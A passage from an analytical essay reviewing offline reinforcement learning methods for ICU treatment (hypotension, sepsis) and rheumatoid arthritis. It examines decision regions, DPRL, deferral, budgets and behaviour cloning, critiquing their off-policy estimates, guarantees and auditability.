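This is largely because the agent chooses only when a patient enters a region, which leaves fewer weights to multiply together, and because it must choose an action that doctors often took. But Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest weights at the 95th percentile, which raises the effective sample size without adding evidence. They gave no uncertainty intervals, so it is hard to tell whether a gain of 0.17 or 0.18 is more than noise.

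### What clinicians did with the summary

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy was short enough to discuss every recommendation with clinicians, who could suggest whether each one made sense or might reflect a hidden difference between patients. The discussions were informal. Nobody planted errors in the policy, counted how many the clinicians found or gave them a longer policy for comparison.

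In the journal version, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) revised the procedure over several rounds of clinician feedback. They added measurements and kept only the hours in which mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, when patients were most likely to need treatment. This left 102,844 patient-hours for training, which the procedure reduced to 19 regions. With four treatments to choose from, each policy takes at most 38 bits to describe, and one chart shows all three learned policies next to the doctors' habits.

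Reading the chart region by region raised doubts about some of the recommendations. In regions 6 and 7, the policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors, although these patients had already received high doses. Patients in region 6 were also on high levels of oxygen, and doctors may have held back fluids for fear of fluid building up in their lungs. In regions 17 and 18, which contain the patients with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, so treatment appeared to make little difference in the data.

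This recommendation was suspect even though it had passed a support threshold. Its discovery is good evidence that people can find a questionable recommendation in a 19-row policy, but weaker evidence that the restriction helps them do so, since Gottesman and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in sepsis policies without the restriction.

The chart also led to a more favourable judgement of two of the policies. In region 2, doctors tended to give vasopressors even though blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements looked normal. The two policies recommended doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues think that recommendation may be reasonable, because the doctors may have been reacting to one borderline number.

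The revised policies scored −0.44, −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for current practice, on a measure that penalises low blood pressure during the stay and death at the end. Their effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The advantage over current practice of the policy trained on survival grew from 0.15 in an earlier iteration to 0.37. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the feedback helped. They may be right, but the feedback also changed which patient-hours the method considered, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

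The method's most serious problem, which more records would not solve, is that it tends to pick out the decision points where missing information could do most harm. It looks for patients whose treatment the recorded measurements fail to predict. Doctors may disagree about how to treat these patients, or they may agree but be responding to something that nobody recorded, such as how a patient looked or what the family wanted. In the second case, the treatments went to different kinds of patients, so comparing their outcomes is misleading. The splitting rule offers some protection, but the 2022 version allows differences of up to one standard deviation on each measurement, and it can't detect differences in things that nobody measured.

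Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which explanation was right by reading the progress notes of 50 patients from around the time their doctors departed from the algorithm's recommendation. The notes contained plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular treatments. A reviewer can therefore see that a recommendation differs from what the doctor did, but cannot learn why.

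In a later paper, *Where do doctors disagree?*, Brown, Raval and colleagues looked only at the decision to give vasopressors and found that the overall arrangement of the regions stayed stable across a range of design choices. Experts also validated a summary of the regions. This eases the worry that small changes in how patients are grouped would produce a completely different map, although the recommendations could still be unstable.

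Researchers could measure how well clinicians catch bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a simulation in which physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors for six patient scenarios, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their prescriptions. They did so in 105 of 228 trials. Some suggestions were unsafe, so the researchers could count how many each physician failed to catch. A study with the same design could directly test whether a shorter policy is easier to audit, by planting errors in a 19-row policy for one group and in a longer policy for another.

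Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, shorten the review without restricting the policy. They search a learned policy for surprising recommendations, such as unexpectedly aggressive treatment, and ask clinicians to check those cases against the medical record. Clinicians read little, as they do with decision regions, but nothing limits what the policy recommends in the cases they don't read.

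### Decision Points RL: only what looks at least as good

Sharma and colleagues added a second condition to the threshold on cases. In their algorithm, Decision Points RL (DPRL), an action a is eligible in state s only if

n(s, a) ≥ N and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in that state. Q̂ is the average result when doctors took the action and then carried on as usual, and V̂ is the average result for all patients in the state. If at least one action passes, the state is a decision point and the agent recommends an eligible action. Otherwise, it outputs DEFER.

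The two groups therefore use "decision point" differently. For Zhang and colleagues it is a state with at least two well-recorded actions. For Sharma and colleagues it is a state with at least one well-recorded action that did no worse than the average. The ward example from earlier, with a threshold of 20 cases, shows how far apart the definitions can be:

| Patients | Survivors by treatment | Zhang and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
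|---|---|---|---|
| Falling blood pressure | A 49 of 70, B 18 of 25, C 4 of 5 | Decision point: A or B | Decision point: B |
| Stable, one death on B | A 88 of 98, B 1 of 2 | Not a decision point | Decision point: A |
| Stable, no deaths on B | A 88 of 98, B 2 of 2 | Not a decision point | Defer |
| Stable, everyone on A | A 90 of 100 | Not a decision point | Decision point: A |

In the last row, DPRL recommends what every doctor already does, so the number of decision points can exceed the number of changes to treatment. The middle rows show that rare treatments still have some influence. DPRL would never recommend B for a stable patient based on two cases, but those two cases determine whether it recommends A or defers.

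The first row shows that a recommendation can rest on little evidence even with a threshold of 20. The rule sets no minimum margin over the average, so treatment B passes with 72% of its patients surviving, compared with 71% overall. If one more patient on B had died, its survival rate would have been 68% and the overall rate 70%. B would then have failed, A would have passed with exactly 70%, and the recommendation would have switched from B to A.

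Once DPRL has identified the decision points, its version for small tables of states builds a reduced problem that contains only those points. Each step in this problem runs from one decision point to the next, however long that takes, and includes the rewards collected along the way. Rarely visited states in between therefore still contribute to the estimates. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an action that leads into a "forest" of good states, each visited only a few times. A method that penalizes uncertainty avoids the forest, but DPRL can recommend entering it because it checks only the number of visits at the entrance, which is high.

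The second condition also limits what the AI can achieve, independently of the threshold. Under it, DPRL evaluates each action on the assumption that doctors then continue as before. Suppose a drug works well only if doctors afterwards reduce fluids faster than they do now. The drug would look worse than average in the records, and DPRL would forbid it however many cases there were.

### Results in a grid, five video games and a hospital

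The grid has 100 squares and allows four moves. Sharma and colleagues generated data from a "careless" expert that moves perfectly except in a few squares, where it makes the worst move 90% of the time. Over 500 random datasets, DPRL's average score matched those of the other methods, and it improved safely on the expert, judged by the worst 5% of runs. SPIBB, which copies the existing policy where cases are few, did worse when it had to estimate that policy from the data, as it would in a hospital. DPRL can be trained without that policy, but evaluating the result from old records still requires an estimate of it.

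The best move in every square of the grid is known, so the test also shows the threshold's downside. As N rose, the best move was eligible in fewer squares and the average score fell. But where several moves remained eligible, DPRL chose a better one more often, and results became safer. The test suits DPRL well because the expert is wrong in only a few places and DPRL makes only a few changes.

For the Atari tests, Sharma and colleagues generated 100,000 moves in each of five games, half from a well-trained agent and half from a weaker one. DPRL learned good policies in all five. The researchers tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 30 and report that 5 worked best in every game, which suggests that stricter limits reduce performance somewhat.

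The hospital data came from 500 hypotensive patients for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The agent could choose among 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels. According to off-policy estimates, DPRL did better than the doctors, while SPIBB, conservative Q-learning and the method that marks down uncertain values did not. With N set to 50, DPRL deferred more than 95% of the time. Sharma and colleagues argue that a physician can review such a policy much faster than the other methods' policies. They did not time any physicians, and they expect the off-policy estimates to be imperfect in parts of the data.

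### What the guarantee is worth

DPRL comes with a proof that it will not do much worse than the policy it replaces. For the version with a table of states, Theorem 1 in the 2024 paper says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

V_max / (1 − γ) · √( ln(C(N) / δ) / N )

Here V_max is an upper limit on a policy's value, γ is the discount and C(N) is the number of state-action pairs with at least N cases. Earlier guarantees depended on the total number of states and actions, most of which may never appear in the data. This guarantee depends only on the well-recorded pairs, which is a theoretical improvement.

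The theorem's guarantee still rules out nothing when N = 50, with 100 qualifying pairs, δ = 0.05 and a discount of 0.98, the value Zhang and colleagues used for hypotension. The logarithm of 100/0.05 is 7.6. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives 0.39, and dividing that by 1 − 0.98 gives a limit on the loss of 19.5 times V_max. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than V_max anyway. Lowering the limit to V_max would require an N of about 19,000, and lowering it to a tenth of V_max would require 1.9 million cases of every recommended action.

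By comparison, SPIBB's bound for a problem with 100 states and four actions allows a loss of about 355 times V_max under the same settings. DPRL's bound is about 18 times tighter, but both are too loose to give a useful guarantee.

The last line of the proof has 2N where the theorem has N. Using 2N would lower the multiple from 19.5 to 13.8 and the required number of cases from 19,000 to 9,500. The preceding step supports the looser bound, with N, but neither version is of practical use. When Sharma and colleagues published the work in 2025, they again described the guarantee as depending only on the counts of frequently observed pairs. A threshold in the tens is still far below the number of cases a bound of this form requires.

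Deferral allows a tighter limit, by a step already in the proof. The agent loses nothing in states where it defers, because the doctors do what they would have done anyway. If only 5% of the time (weighted by the discount) is spent in states where the agent makes a recommendation, the limit shrinks to 5% of 19.5 V_max, or just under V_max. Reducing it to a tenth of V_max would then take about 4,750 cases per action. This is much closer to what a large hospital database could supply, but still almost a hundred times the threshold Sharma and colleagues used.

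A different theorem covers the hypotension policy, because patients' measurements vary continuously, so no two patients are exactly alike. It uses 2N and adds a penalty for treating neighbours as identical. If the term that replaces C(N) were also 100, the limit would be 13.8 times V_max before the penalty. The analysis also counts each patient at most once per neighbourhood, while the experiments counted every neighbouring record. With only 500 training patients, no treatment could have come near the 9,500 separate cases the theorem would need. The case for the policy's safety therefore depends on the experiments and the off-policy estimates.

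### Reviewing a policy that mostly defers

For continuous states, DPRL stores the training data instead of producing a table. When a patient arrives, it finds every recorded state within a set distance, averages the outcomes for each treatment, applies the two conditions and returns a recommendation or DEFER. The distance measure uses 29 features, with weights based on earlier work and expert judgement. A reviewer who wants to know what the policy would do for a new kind of patient has to run the search.

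This makes recommendations easier to trace. Each one comes with at least 50 recorded cases, and a clinician could look them up, check whether they resemble the patient and recalculate the average. The hospital version uses no neural network, whereas the Atari version uses one to compress the game's images into 16 numbers before the search begins, so a person could not easily check what counts as "similar".

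Deferring does less to limit how much an auditor must review. The 1,000 evaluation patients have 58,033 recorded steps. If the agent defers on 95% of these, it still makes about 2,900 recommendations, or roughly three per patient. A doctor at the bedside can easily consider three recommendations during a stay. But an auditor who wants to approve the policy in advance has no finite list to read, because the next patient will be at a slightly different point among the 29 features. Zhang and colleagues could show clinicians a complete policy because they had clustered the patients. Sharma and colleagues could not, even though they deferred far more often.

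Frequent deferral also makes it important to understand the DEFER output, which covers two situations. The agent defers when it has data on too few similar patients, and also when it has enough data but no well-recorded treatment did better than average. A hospital might respond to the first by collecting more data and to the second by leaving current practice alone. The algorithm could easily report which situation applies, but the policy as defined does not.

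Doctors still make more than 95% of decisions, and these remain unexplained. The agent's estimates also depend on how doctors treat patients afterwards. The continuous version looks only one step ahead, valuing a treatment by what happened to past patients under the care they went on to receive. If doctors change their habits, or if the agent recommends something different a few hours later, the stored outcomes no longer reflect what will happen.

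Instead of counting cases, an agent could decide when to defer using the method in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, which finds a set of policies that all perform close to the best and abstains where they disagree. The agent could then defer even on a patient with many similar cases if the data do not settle which treatment is best. This might work better than a count for the ward's falling-blood-pressure patients, since A and B are only two percentage points apart. But the reason for a deferral would be harder to trace, because a reviewer would have to examine a set of competing policies instead of a list of cases.

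### Capping the number of departures

*Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) limits departures from the behaviour policy more directly, by giving the agent a budget B for how many it may make in one run. Once the agent has used up the budget, it follows the behaviour policy for the rest of the run.

The agent has to learn when a departure is worth its price. Its value estimates therefore take the remaining budget b as an extra input. The value of reaching state s′ with some budget left is

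V(s′, b) = the larger of max Q(s′, b − 1, a′) and the average of Q(s′, b, a′) under the behaviour policy

The first quantity is the value of taking the best-looking action now and having one fewer departure left for later, and the second is the value of following existing practice and keeping the budget intact. With b = 0, only the second is available. With an unlimited budget, the formula becomes ordinary Q-learning. Liu and colleagues prove that repeating these updates leads to the best policy that stays within the budget, provided the values are exact. In practice, neural networks estimate the values. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the method performed better overall than the leading offline algorithms of the time.

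Liu and colleagues argue that a budget is easier to tune and explain than the strength of a statistical penalty. A hospital committee could debate whether an agent should be allowed to depart from usual care twice per stay, and an auditor checking a patient's log would then find at most two departures. DPRL can't guarantee such a limit, because the number of recommendations it makes depends on the data and on which patients arrive.

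The budget limits how often the agent departs from practice but doesn't require evidence for the departures it makes. With a budget of one, the ward agent could use its only departure to recommend treatment C, based on evidence from five patients. Fewer departures mean fewer chances for extrapolation errors to build up, but the agent will tend to depart where its estimates are highest, which may be where they are most inflated. The budget also makes the policy harder to read, because two patients in the same condition can get different recommendations if one has already used up the budget. A complete description therefore needs a separate entry for every possible remaining budget.

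### How often the agent has to choose

Zhang and colleagues developed decision points partly to avoid fixed time steps, which force an agent to choose every hour or every four hours even when there is nothing to decide. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured how much step length matters. They used 18,377 intensive-care stays and trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, keeping the patients and the rest of the method the same. All the policies used BCQ, which excludes treatments that doctors were unlikely to choose.

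Shorter steps made the policies much harder to check. When Sun and Tang evaluated each policy on data with its own step length, the effective sample size was 48 for one-hour steps and 306 for eight-hour steps, out of about 2,760 test patients. An agent that chooses eight times as often has more opportunities to differ from the doctors. The step length of the evaluation data mattered more here than the policy did, since the one-hour policy had an effective sample size of 341 on records with eight-hour steps, slightly more than the eight-hour policy's 306.

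Acting less often makes an agent easier to evaluate, but it may also make the agent miss some chances to help. Across the evaluations, the policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and most consistently, at least when the estimate of doctors' habits came from a comparison with similar patients. The differences were small. When each policy was evaluated at its own step length, the one-hour policy scored 95.8 and the eight-hour policy 94.1, with overlapping intervals. The doctors also scored 94.1.

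Decision regions are meant to avoid this trade-off by following the patient in short steps but requiring a choice only where the records support one. Sun and Tang did not test decision regions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of shorter steps would remain. In their study, barring unlikely treatments was not enough to keep the learned policies close to familiar practice. The policies used the 25 dose combinations in very different proportions from the doctors, and Sun and Tang warn that this could limit the policies' use in hospitals.

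## Recommending what most doctors do: rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis

Doing what most doctors did is about the most cautious policy a program can learn from medical records. Anton Matsson, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and three colleagues built such policies for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. "Behavior cloning" means training a model to predict what the people in the records did next. The policies use small decision trees and recommend only common treatments, so they combine a simple model with a restriction. The study also tested policies with only the restriction or only the simple model, which gives some idea of what each contributes.

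### A shortlist in every leaf

The method starts by fitting a decision tree that predicts a doctor's choice from the patient's condition. The tree's questions sort patients into groups, called leaves, and the mix of treatments in a leaf gives an estimate p(a | s) of how often doctors choose each one for such patients. The policy keeps only the k most common treatments in the leaf:

π(a | s) = p(a | s) / (total of p over the k most common treatments) if a is one of them, otherwise 0

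With k = 1, the policy always recommends the most common treatment. With k = 2, ward patients with falling blood pressure would get treatment A 74% of the time, B 26% of the time, and never C. In practice, a doctor would choose between A and B, using the percentages as a guide. When k equals the total number of treatments, the policy reproduces what doctors do.

A second version averages the outcomes of each treatment within the leaf and always recommends whichever of the top k did best. On the ward, where 72% survived on B and 70% on A, it would recommend B for everyone with falling blood pressure.

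Like BCQ's filter, the ranking doesn't require a minimum number of cases for a treatment and never leads the agent to defer. Only two of the ward's 100 stable patients received B, but B still ranks among the top two treatments. If both of those patients survived, the outcome-guided version would recommend B for every stable patient. Each leaf had to contain at least 1% to 5% of the training samples, depending on the settings, but the individual treatments in a leaf had no minimum.

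### One patient, two trees

Rheumatoid arthritis is a chronic disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Treatment usually starts with a conventional drug such as methotrexate. If that fails, doctors often add a biologic drug, typically a TNF inhibitor, which blocks an inflammatory protein called tumour necrosis factor. The study sorts treatments into eight options, including no drug. Doctors track the disease with a clinical index. Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 separates low from moderate disease activity.

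Most patients leave an appointment on the same treatment they arrived with. A single decision tree fitted to these data repeatedly split on the previous treatment, then repeated the same splits in each branch. Matsson and colleagues therefore fitted three trees, one for the choice of first biologic or similar drug, one for whether a patient switches treatment at a later visit, and one for which treatment those who switch receive.

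The switch tree has eight leaves and the treatment tree has four, as printed by Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work. Take a patient who is on a conventional drug, has high disease activity and has had arthritis for two years. The switch tree asks three questions:

- Is the patient on a conventional drug alone? Yes.
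- Is disease activity high? Yes.
- Has the patient had arthritis for more than 3.5 years? No.

In this leaf, 62% of patients switched, the highest rate in the tree. The treatment tree first separates out patients who were on a TNF inhibitor alone, then splits the rest by whether they were on a conventional drug. Of those who were, 55% moved to a TNF inhibitor combined with a conventional drug.

Multiplying the two figures gives the combination a probability of 0.62 × 0.55, or 34%. Staying on the current drug has a probability of 38%, and the other six options share the remaining 28%. With k = 1, the policy therefore recommends staying on a drug that isn't controlling the disease. Most doctors would change it, but they disagree about what to change it to, so no single alternative is more likely than staying. With k = 2, the doctor would see both options, weighted 53% to 47% in favour of staying.

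In each of the other seven leaves, fewer than half the patients switched, so the k = 1 policy recommends staying there too. On the printed trees, the policy therefore means starting the usual first biologic and never changing it, though the trees from the study's repeated runs may differ. A reader can work this out in a few minutes, which is a good argument for small trees, but it is also easy to miss. Matsson and colleagues describe the treatment tree as showing what the k = 1 policy would recommend when patients switch, although by their own formula the policy wouldn't recommend switching to anyone.

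The thesis and the paper also differ on one of the four leaves in the treatment tree. For patients who restart treatment after a period without drugs, Matsson gives the most common choice as a biologic that is not a TNF inhibitor, at 32%, while the paper's text gives a TNF inhibitor alone. The difference may be a slip or the result of refitting the tree, which could easily change the most common choice when its share is only 32%.

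The outcome-guided version has a less visible problem. For the patient above, it compares people who stayed on a conventional drug with people who moved to the combination. Those who stayed come from the patient's own leaf in the switch tree, so they all had high disease activity. Those who moved come from the treatment tree, which puts everyone who left a conventional drug in one leaf. The switch tree's percentages imply that about six in ten of them did not have high disease activity. Those patients would probably have had better scores at the next visit on any treatment, which makes switching look more effective than it is.

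### Fifty splits of the records

For arthritis, Matsson and colleagues used American registry data on 1,565 patients who were starting their first biologic or similar drug and had at least two years of follow-up. The reward at each visit was 10 minus the disease index at the next visit. For sepsis, they used data from the first 24 hours of care for 11,482 patients, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the possible actions. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

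They randomly split each dataset into training and test patients 50 times and repeated the whole procedure for each split. The test set contained half of the arthritis patients and a fifth of the sepsis patients. For comparison, they trained four reinforcement learning policies and included a policy that picked treatments at random. The table gives each policy's estimated value, where higher is better, and its effective sample size.

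| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Top two, in doctors' proportions | 0.0 | 566 | 74.6 | 278 |
| Top three, in doctors' proportions | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among top two | 1.2 | 19.2 | 80.7 | 15.5 |
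| Best outcome among top three | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on clusters of patients | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| BCQ | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

In sepsis, the doctors' reward of 71.6 corresponds to 85.8% survival, and the k = 1 policy's 74.1 to about 87%. The k = 1 estimate has an effective sample of only 64 patients, and rewards in the middle half of the 50 splits ranged from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' score. The evidence is better for k = 3, which has an estimated survival of 87.6% and an effective sample ten times as large. However, the k = 3 policy leaves the doctor to choose among three dose combinations. Its score is evidence for avoiding the 22 less common combinations in each leaf, but little evidence of which of the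 remaining three is best.

The gain in arthritis looks better supported. With k = 1, the estimated disease index is 1.8 points lower per visit than under the doctors, and the effective sample includes about half the test patients. The ranges for the two policies are well apart. Matsson and colleagues call these ranges confidence intervals, but they are interquartile ranges, which leave out half of the splits. The splits also share patients, so the ranges understate the uncertainty.

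Another reason to doubt the arthritis result is that patients often stay on a drug because it is working, which can make a policy of never switching look better than it is. Importance weighting corrects for this only as far as the tree separates healthier patients from sicker ones. The largest leaf of the printed switch tree contains 61% of the samples and mixes patients in remission with patients whose disease is moderately active. If doctors change treatment more often when the disease is active, the patients in that leaf who stay on their drug are healthier than the leaf's average. Matsson and colleagues warn about unrecorded influences, but a tree this coarse can also leave bias from disease activity, which the registry recorded.

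Another experiment adds to the doubt, because raising the probability of switching by up to 50 percentage points lowered estimated disease activity for most values of k. Arthritis care might improve with less switching for some patients and more for others, but these estimates can't show which patients those are. The variance also grew sharply as the policies switched more.

The version published in 2026 still concludes that policies of this kind "can outperform current practice". For now, that is a reasonable hypothesis. The sepsis results support it moderately, but the arthritis results have another plausible explanation. Although the study's code is public, outsiders will find the arthritis results difficult to check because the registry's records are available only through a commercial subscription.

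### A 99% survival rate from random doses

In sepsis, the policy that picks doses at random has the highest estimated value, 97.9, which corresponds to a survival rate of 99%. The estimate is based on an effective sample of 1.6 patients out of 2,297.

With so few effective records, a single chart can dominate the estimate. About 86% of the patients survived, so the dominant chart usually belongs to a survivor and the estimate is near 100. If that patient died, the estimate is much lower. The middle half of the estimates across splits ranged from 59.7 to 99.6. The study labels its figures as averages, but this one is too high to be a mean, because if a quarter of the estimates are at or below 59.7 and none can exceed 100, the mean is at most about 90. It is probably a median, which would hide the splits where the random policy appeared to do badly.

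The same doubt applies to any high score from a small effective sample, including deep Q-learning's 89.3 from 1.7 patients and the outcome-guided policy's 85.3 from 6.9. Ranking the sepsis policies by estimated value alone would put random dosing first. Even in arthritis, the random policy scored higher than both the doctors and the k = 1 policy.

BCQ's results are more surprising because its filter is meant to keep a policy near the data, but its effective sample size was only 7.3 in arthritis and 19.3 in sepsis. Among the treatments that pass the filter, BCQ picks the one with the highest estimated value, which may not be the one most doctors chose. These differences add up, even though the median arthritis patient has only four decisions. If doctors made the policy's choice 30% of the time at each visit, all four decisions would match for fewer than 1% of patients, or about six of the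 779 in the test set.

### What the tree does and what the restriction does

The tree-based policies are fairly easy to compare because they use the same trees whatever the value of k. In sepsis, the effective sample size ranges from 7 to 629, depending on how the policy chooses among the treatments in a leaf. A reviewer would find the trees equally easy to read for every policy, but could trust the claimed value of only some policies.

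Among the reinforcement learning policies, Q-learning on clusters of patients produces a finite table that a person could read row by row, but nothing restricts it to common treatments, and its effective sample size in arthritis was 3. BCQ does have a restriction, but its policy is a neural network that nobody can read, and its effective sample size was 7. A simple form is enough to make a policy readable, but to check its value, we also need it to stay close to what doctors do.

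How the policy chooses among eligible treatments matters as much as which treatments are eligible. With k = 2, both versions of the policy use the same tree and the same two treatments per leaf. The effective sample is 566 in arthritis and 278 in sepsis when the policy follows the doctors' proportions, but 19 and 16 when it picks the treatment with the better outcome. With samples this small, a reviewer could approve every shortlist and still be unable to confirm the policy's value. The k = 1 policy avoids this problem because the only eligible treatment in each leaf is the one doctors chose most often.

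Matsson and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's full history, to predict what doctors would do, but they didn't derive a policy from it. A policy that recommended the treatment the network predicted as most likely would probably be about as easy to evaluate as the k = 1 policy but much harder to read. Comparing the two would directly test whether a policy can be easy to evaluate without being easy to read.

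Using the simpler trees instead of the network reduced predictive accuracy little, if at all, here. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the combined trees scored 94.9 in arthritis and the network 91.8. In sepsis the network was slightly ahead, 88.1 to 86.8. Part of the arthritis score, however, comes from the easy task of predicting that people will stay on their medication. In a related experiment, Matsson found that a tree given only the previous treatment scored 94.7, compared with 96.5 for one that also had the current measurements and a summary of the patient's history. A model can therefore score high without predicting well at the visits where doctors change the treatment.

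The evidence that the policy is easy to read is weaker than the evidence that it can be checked. Matsson and colleagues draw trees only for arthritis. For sepsis, their settings allowed trees up to nine questions deep and required at least 1% of samples in each leaf, so a single tree could have had as many as 100 leaves. They also report no test of whether clinicians could predict the policy's recommendations or find errors in it.

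### When most doctors are too slow to act

Recommending the most common treatment works badly if that treatment is a mistake. Combining many doctors' decisions cancels out individual errors but preserves habits the doctors share.

Doctors treating diabetes may have such a habit. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied 1.3 million visits by 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Doctors left treatment unchanged in 51.2% of the visits where HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was above the 7% target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect "clinical inertia", in which doctors fail to step up treatment because they lack time or expertise. Some of these decisions may have been right, since patients' preferences also affect treatment.

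A policy that recommends the most common choice would make the habit worse. If a tree put all the above-target visits in one leaf, the k = 1 policy would recommend no change at every one of them, even though doctors stepped up treatment in 40.3% of them. A finer tree would do better wherever a particular increase was the most common choice, but doctors can choose among many drugs, so their decisions to change treatment are split among many options, as they were for the arthritis patient.

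Methods that penalise unfamiliar actions can also end up recommending what most doctors do. Nambiar and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning on the diabetes records, and it stepped up treatment in 37.8% of the above-target visits, slightly less often than the doctors. When they rebalanced the training data so that each of the 13 actions appeared equally often, the rate rose to 76.1% and the policy's estimated value rose from 3.7 to 5.7, compared with −6.7 for the doctors.

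Rebalancing does the opposite of a support restriction. The rarest action made up 0.01% of visits, or roughly 80 in the training set, and rebalancing increased its share by a factor of up to 776. Those 80 visits then counted as much as the hundreds of thousands in which doctors changed nothing, although they contained no more information. The new policy also broke more safety rules. Under one guideline, doctors should not start patients over 70 on sulphonylureas, a class of diabetes drug. The policy complied in 93.1% of the relevant visits, down from 98.7% before rebalancing. Hard-coding the guidelines would fix that, but doing so lowered the policy's estimated value to 4.7.

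Matsson and colleagues defend recommending the most common treatment on the grounds that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". They don't claim it is the best treatment the data could reveal. In the diabetes study, the policy agreed with the doctors at 62.5% of visits before rebalancing and 41.3% afterwards. Patients averaged 18 visits. If agreement at one visit were independent of agreement at the next, the original policy would match the doctors at every visit for about three of the 14,000 or so test patients, and the rebalanced policy would do so for none. The true numbers are probably higher, because real agreement comes in runs and some patients had few visits. Even so, the records provide little basis for preferring a score of 5.7 to one of 3.7.

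The defence gives good reason to distrust the rebalanced policy's score, but it doesn't show that the common treatment is a good one. Off-policy evaluation can show that following the majority would probably do no worse than current practice, while a better treatment that few doctors use remains untested. In diabetes, restricting the AI in this way could make it much less capable.

A readable tree could still help expose the habit. A diabetes specialist would find it hard to overlook a leaf labelled "above target" with the recommendation "no change", and setting k to 2 would show the most common alternative beside it. A hospital could then compare the two options in a trial, which would provide the evidence missing from the old records.

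## The AI Clinician: frequent actions only, and still hard to audit

The AI Clinician, the best-known program for choosing sepsis treatment, could recommend only treatments that doctors had repeatedly given to similar patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Critics soon questioned its advice and its claimed benefit. Members of the team later checked it for dangerous recommendations and tested how intensive-care doctors respond to such advice.

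### Seven hundred and fifty kinds of patient

Komorowski and colleagues built the system from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They used 48 variables to describe each patient every four hours for up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which served as the states. The actions were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

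For each state and treatment, the team counted which states patients moved to next and turned the counts into probabilities. They then used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy and calculates its value in every state. It switches each state to the treatment with the highest estimated value, then repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

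To make the system safer, the team limited it to treatments that doctors chose often and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. A transition usually means a state, a treatment and the next state, so it is not entirely clear from the wording what had to occur five times. Choudhary and colleagues later raised the threshold to more than 20 times in ICU-Sepsis, which follows the same design.

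Five cases is a low threshold. The training data covered 13,666 admissions with at most 18 steps each, or an average of no more than 13 cases per treatment per state. About 81% of the Boston patients were alive after 90 days. If five such patients receive a treatment that makes no difference, there is a 35% chance that all five survive. As described, the rule also allows several of the five cases to come from one patient.

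A higher threshold discards more evidence. Alif and colleagues calculate that in ICU-Sepsis, doctors give at least one treatment below the threshold in 48% of stays. The model leaves out what happened after those treatments. The model alone therefore narrows survival under the doctors' policy only to between 42% and 89%, even though the charts record how their patients fared.

Komorowski and colleagues called the recommendations "clinically interpretable". Their evidence was a second model, fitted to find which measurements best predicted the doses, most of which were sensible. Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations applies to this second model. A reviewer could print the policy as a table of 750 rows, but each row would stand for a cluster of points in dozens of dimensions, with no short description such as "low blood pressure, already on vasopressors". The restriction shortens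 the list of treatments in each row but doesn't make it clearer which patients the row covers.

### A score with almost no room for deaths

At the test hospitals, the AI policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The AI policy's score came from importance weighting. To avoid giving zero weight to patients whose treatment differed from the recommendations, the team assumed that the policy would choose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 combinations 1% of the time. Those patients still add very little information. If doctors were equally likely to choose either treatment, a step that matches the recommendation counts about 2,400 times as much as one that doesn't, and these factors multiply over a patient's stay.

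The score of 84.5 looks too high. The formula reduces the final reward by 1% for every step after the first, so a survivor with the full 18 steps contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. Half the patients at the test hospitals stayed in intensive care for at least 2.9 days, so records of about 18 steps were common. The score therefore implies that nearly everyone would survive, although 16% of these patients died at those hospitals.

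A likely explanation is that a handful of survivors, perhaps one at a time, dominated the estimates, as happened with the random sepsis policy that appeared to save 99% of patients. The middle half of the estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7. When the team repeated the test with slow laboratory results delayed by four hours, the median was 85.1 and the middle half ran from 85.1 to 86.0. These values match the contribution of a single survivor, which is 85.1 with 17 steps and 86.0 with 16.

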